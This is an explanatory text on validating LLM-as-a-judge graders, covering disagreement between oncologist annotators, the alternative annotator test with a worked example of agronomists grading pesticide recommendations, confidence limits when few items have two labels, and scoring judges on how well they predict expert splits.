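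Missing clinical information accounted for 7 of the 16 disagreements. Oncologist A followed the written definitions, which required facts such as earlier treatments and how well the patient copes with daily activities. Oncologist B often considered the genetic findings enough to judge the treatment, and chose "insufficient information" in only 1 of the 10 cases where that was the benchmark's answer. Three other disagreements were about whether an approved drug also had to be the best option. Ashrafi and colleagues deliberately left all 16 unresolved. An adjudicator would mostly have been choosing between two readings of the task, and a clearer instruction could settle which reading applies in every case.

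Disagreement among experts doesn't explain every error by an LLM judge. Both oncologists chose "partially supported" for 8 of the 10 cases with that label in the benchmark. GPT-4o, with a detailed checklist in its prompt, called the treatment unsupported in all 10 cases.

A judge's kappa with an expert can be close to the kappa between two experts even when the judge misses fine distinctions that the experts often agree on. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge labelled what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disagreed with it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts, and the paper infers that much of the difficulty lies in the categories. But when both experts chose the same one of the four categories, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. It matched them 85.2% of the time once the categories were merged into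 "kept" and "dropped".

### The alternative annotator test

A developer may want to know whether an LLM judge is good enough to replace a person, who also makes mistakes. Comparing the judge with an average of several people favours the judge, as in the GRAND-ROUNDS comparison. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed more closely with the average human score than individual people agreed with each other.

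*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares an LLM judge with a group of people, and another person with the same group.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The developer leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person matches more of the remaining people.
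3. The developer calculates ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and ρ_person, the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. It is 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
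5. The developer repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three agronomists and an LLM judge grade 100 spraying recommendations. Twelve of them name invented products such as Tarlovex 200, and the agronomists fail all 12 while the judge passes them. Each agronomist also carelessly misgrades 8 other answers. No two agronomists misgrade the same one, and the judge grades all 24 correctly.

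The developer leaves out one agronomist, then checks whether the judge or that agronomist better matches the other two. The judge does better on 8 answers, the agronomist on 12, and they tie on the remaining 80.

ρ_judge = (80 + 8) / 100 = 0.88

ρ_agronomist = (80 + 12) / 100 = 0.92

The judge is behind by 0.04, well within the allowance of 0.2, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The numbers are the same for the other two agronomists, so the judge wins against all three and passes, even though it missed every invented product. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.09 and the judge would fail.

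The test gives a careless mistake and a missed false entity the same weight, so a developer who uses it for pesticide advice should choose a small allowance and count missed false entities separately.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 as judges on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one judge passed with some type of prompt. Without worked examples or other additions to the prompt, no judge passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, which both have expert labels. On images of skin lesions, the judges passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, so passing on one criterion doesn't mean a judge will pass on another.

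Passing also means little if the human annotators are poor graders. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a judge beat all three human annotators, but they were graduate students in language processing, so the result does not show that the judge could replace a physician. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labeled 90 items from research abstracts. Their kappa was 0.17, and the non-expert agreed no better with any of the other raters. A judge could easily beat such a rater, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the human annotators agreed with each other.

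Replacing one person is also easier than replacing several. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that a model could replace one human rater on all eight of its medical and economics tasks, but on the economics tasks it could not replace two raters for every criterion.

### When few items have more than one label

Experts are expensive, so developers often get a second expert's label for only a small share of items. Suppose agronomists grade 1,000 answers, but a second agronomist grades only 50 of them. If the two agree on 40 of the 50, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A judge that matches the agronomists on 75% of all 1,000 answers could therefore agree with them much less often than another agronomist would, or slightly more often. Running the judge on more answers would not help, because the uncertainty comes from having only 50 answers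 graded by two agronomists.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the alternative annotator test to data in which each person labels only a few items. In simulations, a judge that was worse than the human annotators passed the test less than 5% of the time. The results hardly changed when each person labelled a single item instead of all of them. Tasks with few labels per item, or with only two possible verdicts, needed more items.

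Like every test based on human labels, it cannot reveal errors that people and the judge share.

### Predicting how experts split

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "pass" and "fail", a judge that always returns the majority verdict gets the highest possible ρ_judge. Such a judge gives the same verdict whether the experts are unanimous or split two to one. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) warns that judges can agree strongly with combined human labels without capturing how much people disagree.

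Suppose 60 of 100 agronomists pass a recommendation, and a judge gives "pass" a probability of 99%. The judge has the right majority verdict but the wrong split. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to reduce this kind of error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who choose a verdict, q is the judge's probability for it, and the sum runs over all verdicts. In the example,

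D = 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18

A judge that gave "pass" a probability of 60% would get a perfect score of 0. *Human-Residual Steering* pursues the same goal by adjusting the judge's internal activations while it grades, without retraining it.

The right split also depends on whose opinions count. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge should model the preferences of a defined target population. For pesticide advice, that could mean agronomists in the farmer's region. A split between people differs from rating indeterminacy, where one person finds several ratings reasonable. Sixty agronomists could be certain of "pass" and forty certain of "fail", which is a split without indeterminacy.

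Some of the disagreement among experts may be due to mistakes. In the medical study, individual annotators found only about a fifth of the confirmed errors, so a judge that predicted their verdicts perfectly would give most false statements a high probability of being correct. Before training a judge on experts' conflicting verdicts, a developer should have an adjudicator recheck a sample of the items to find out how much of the disagreement comes from oversight.
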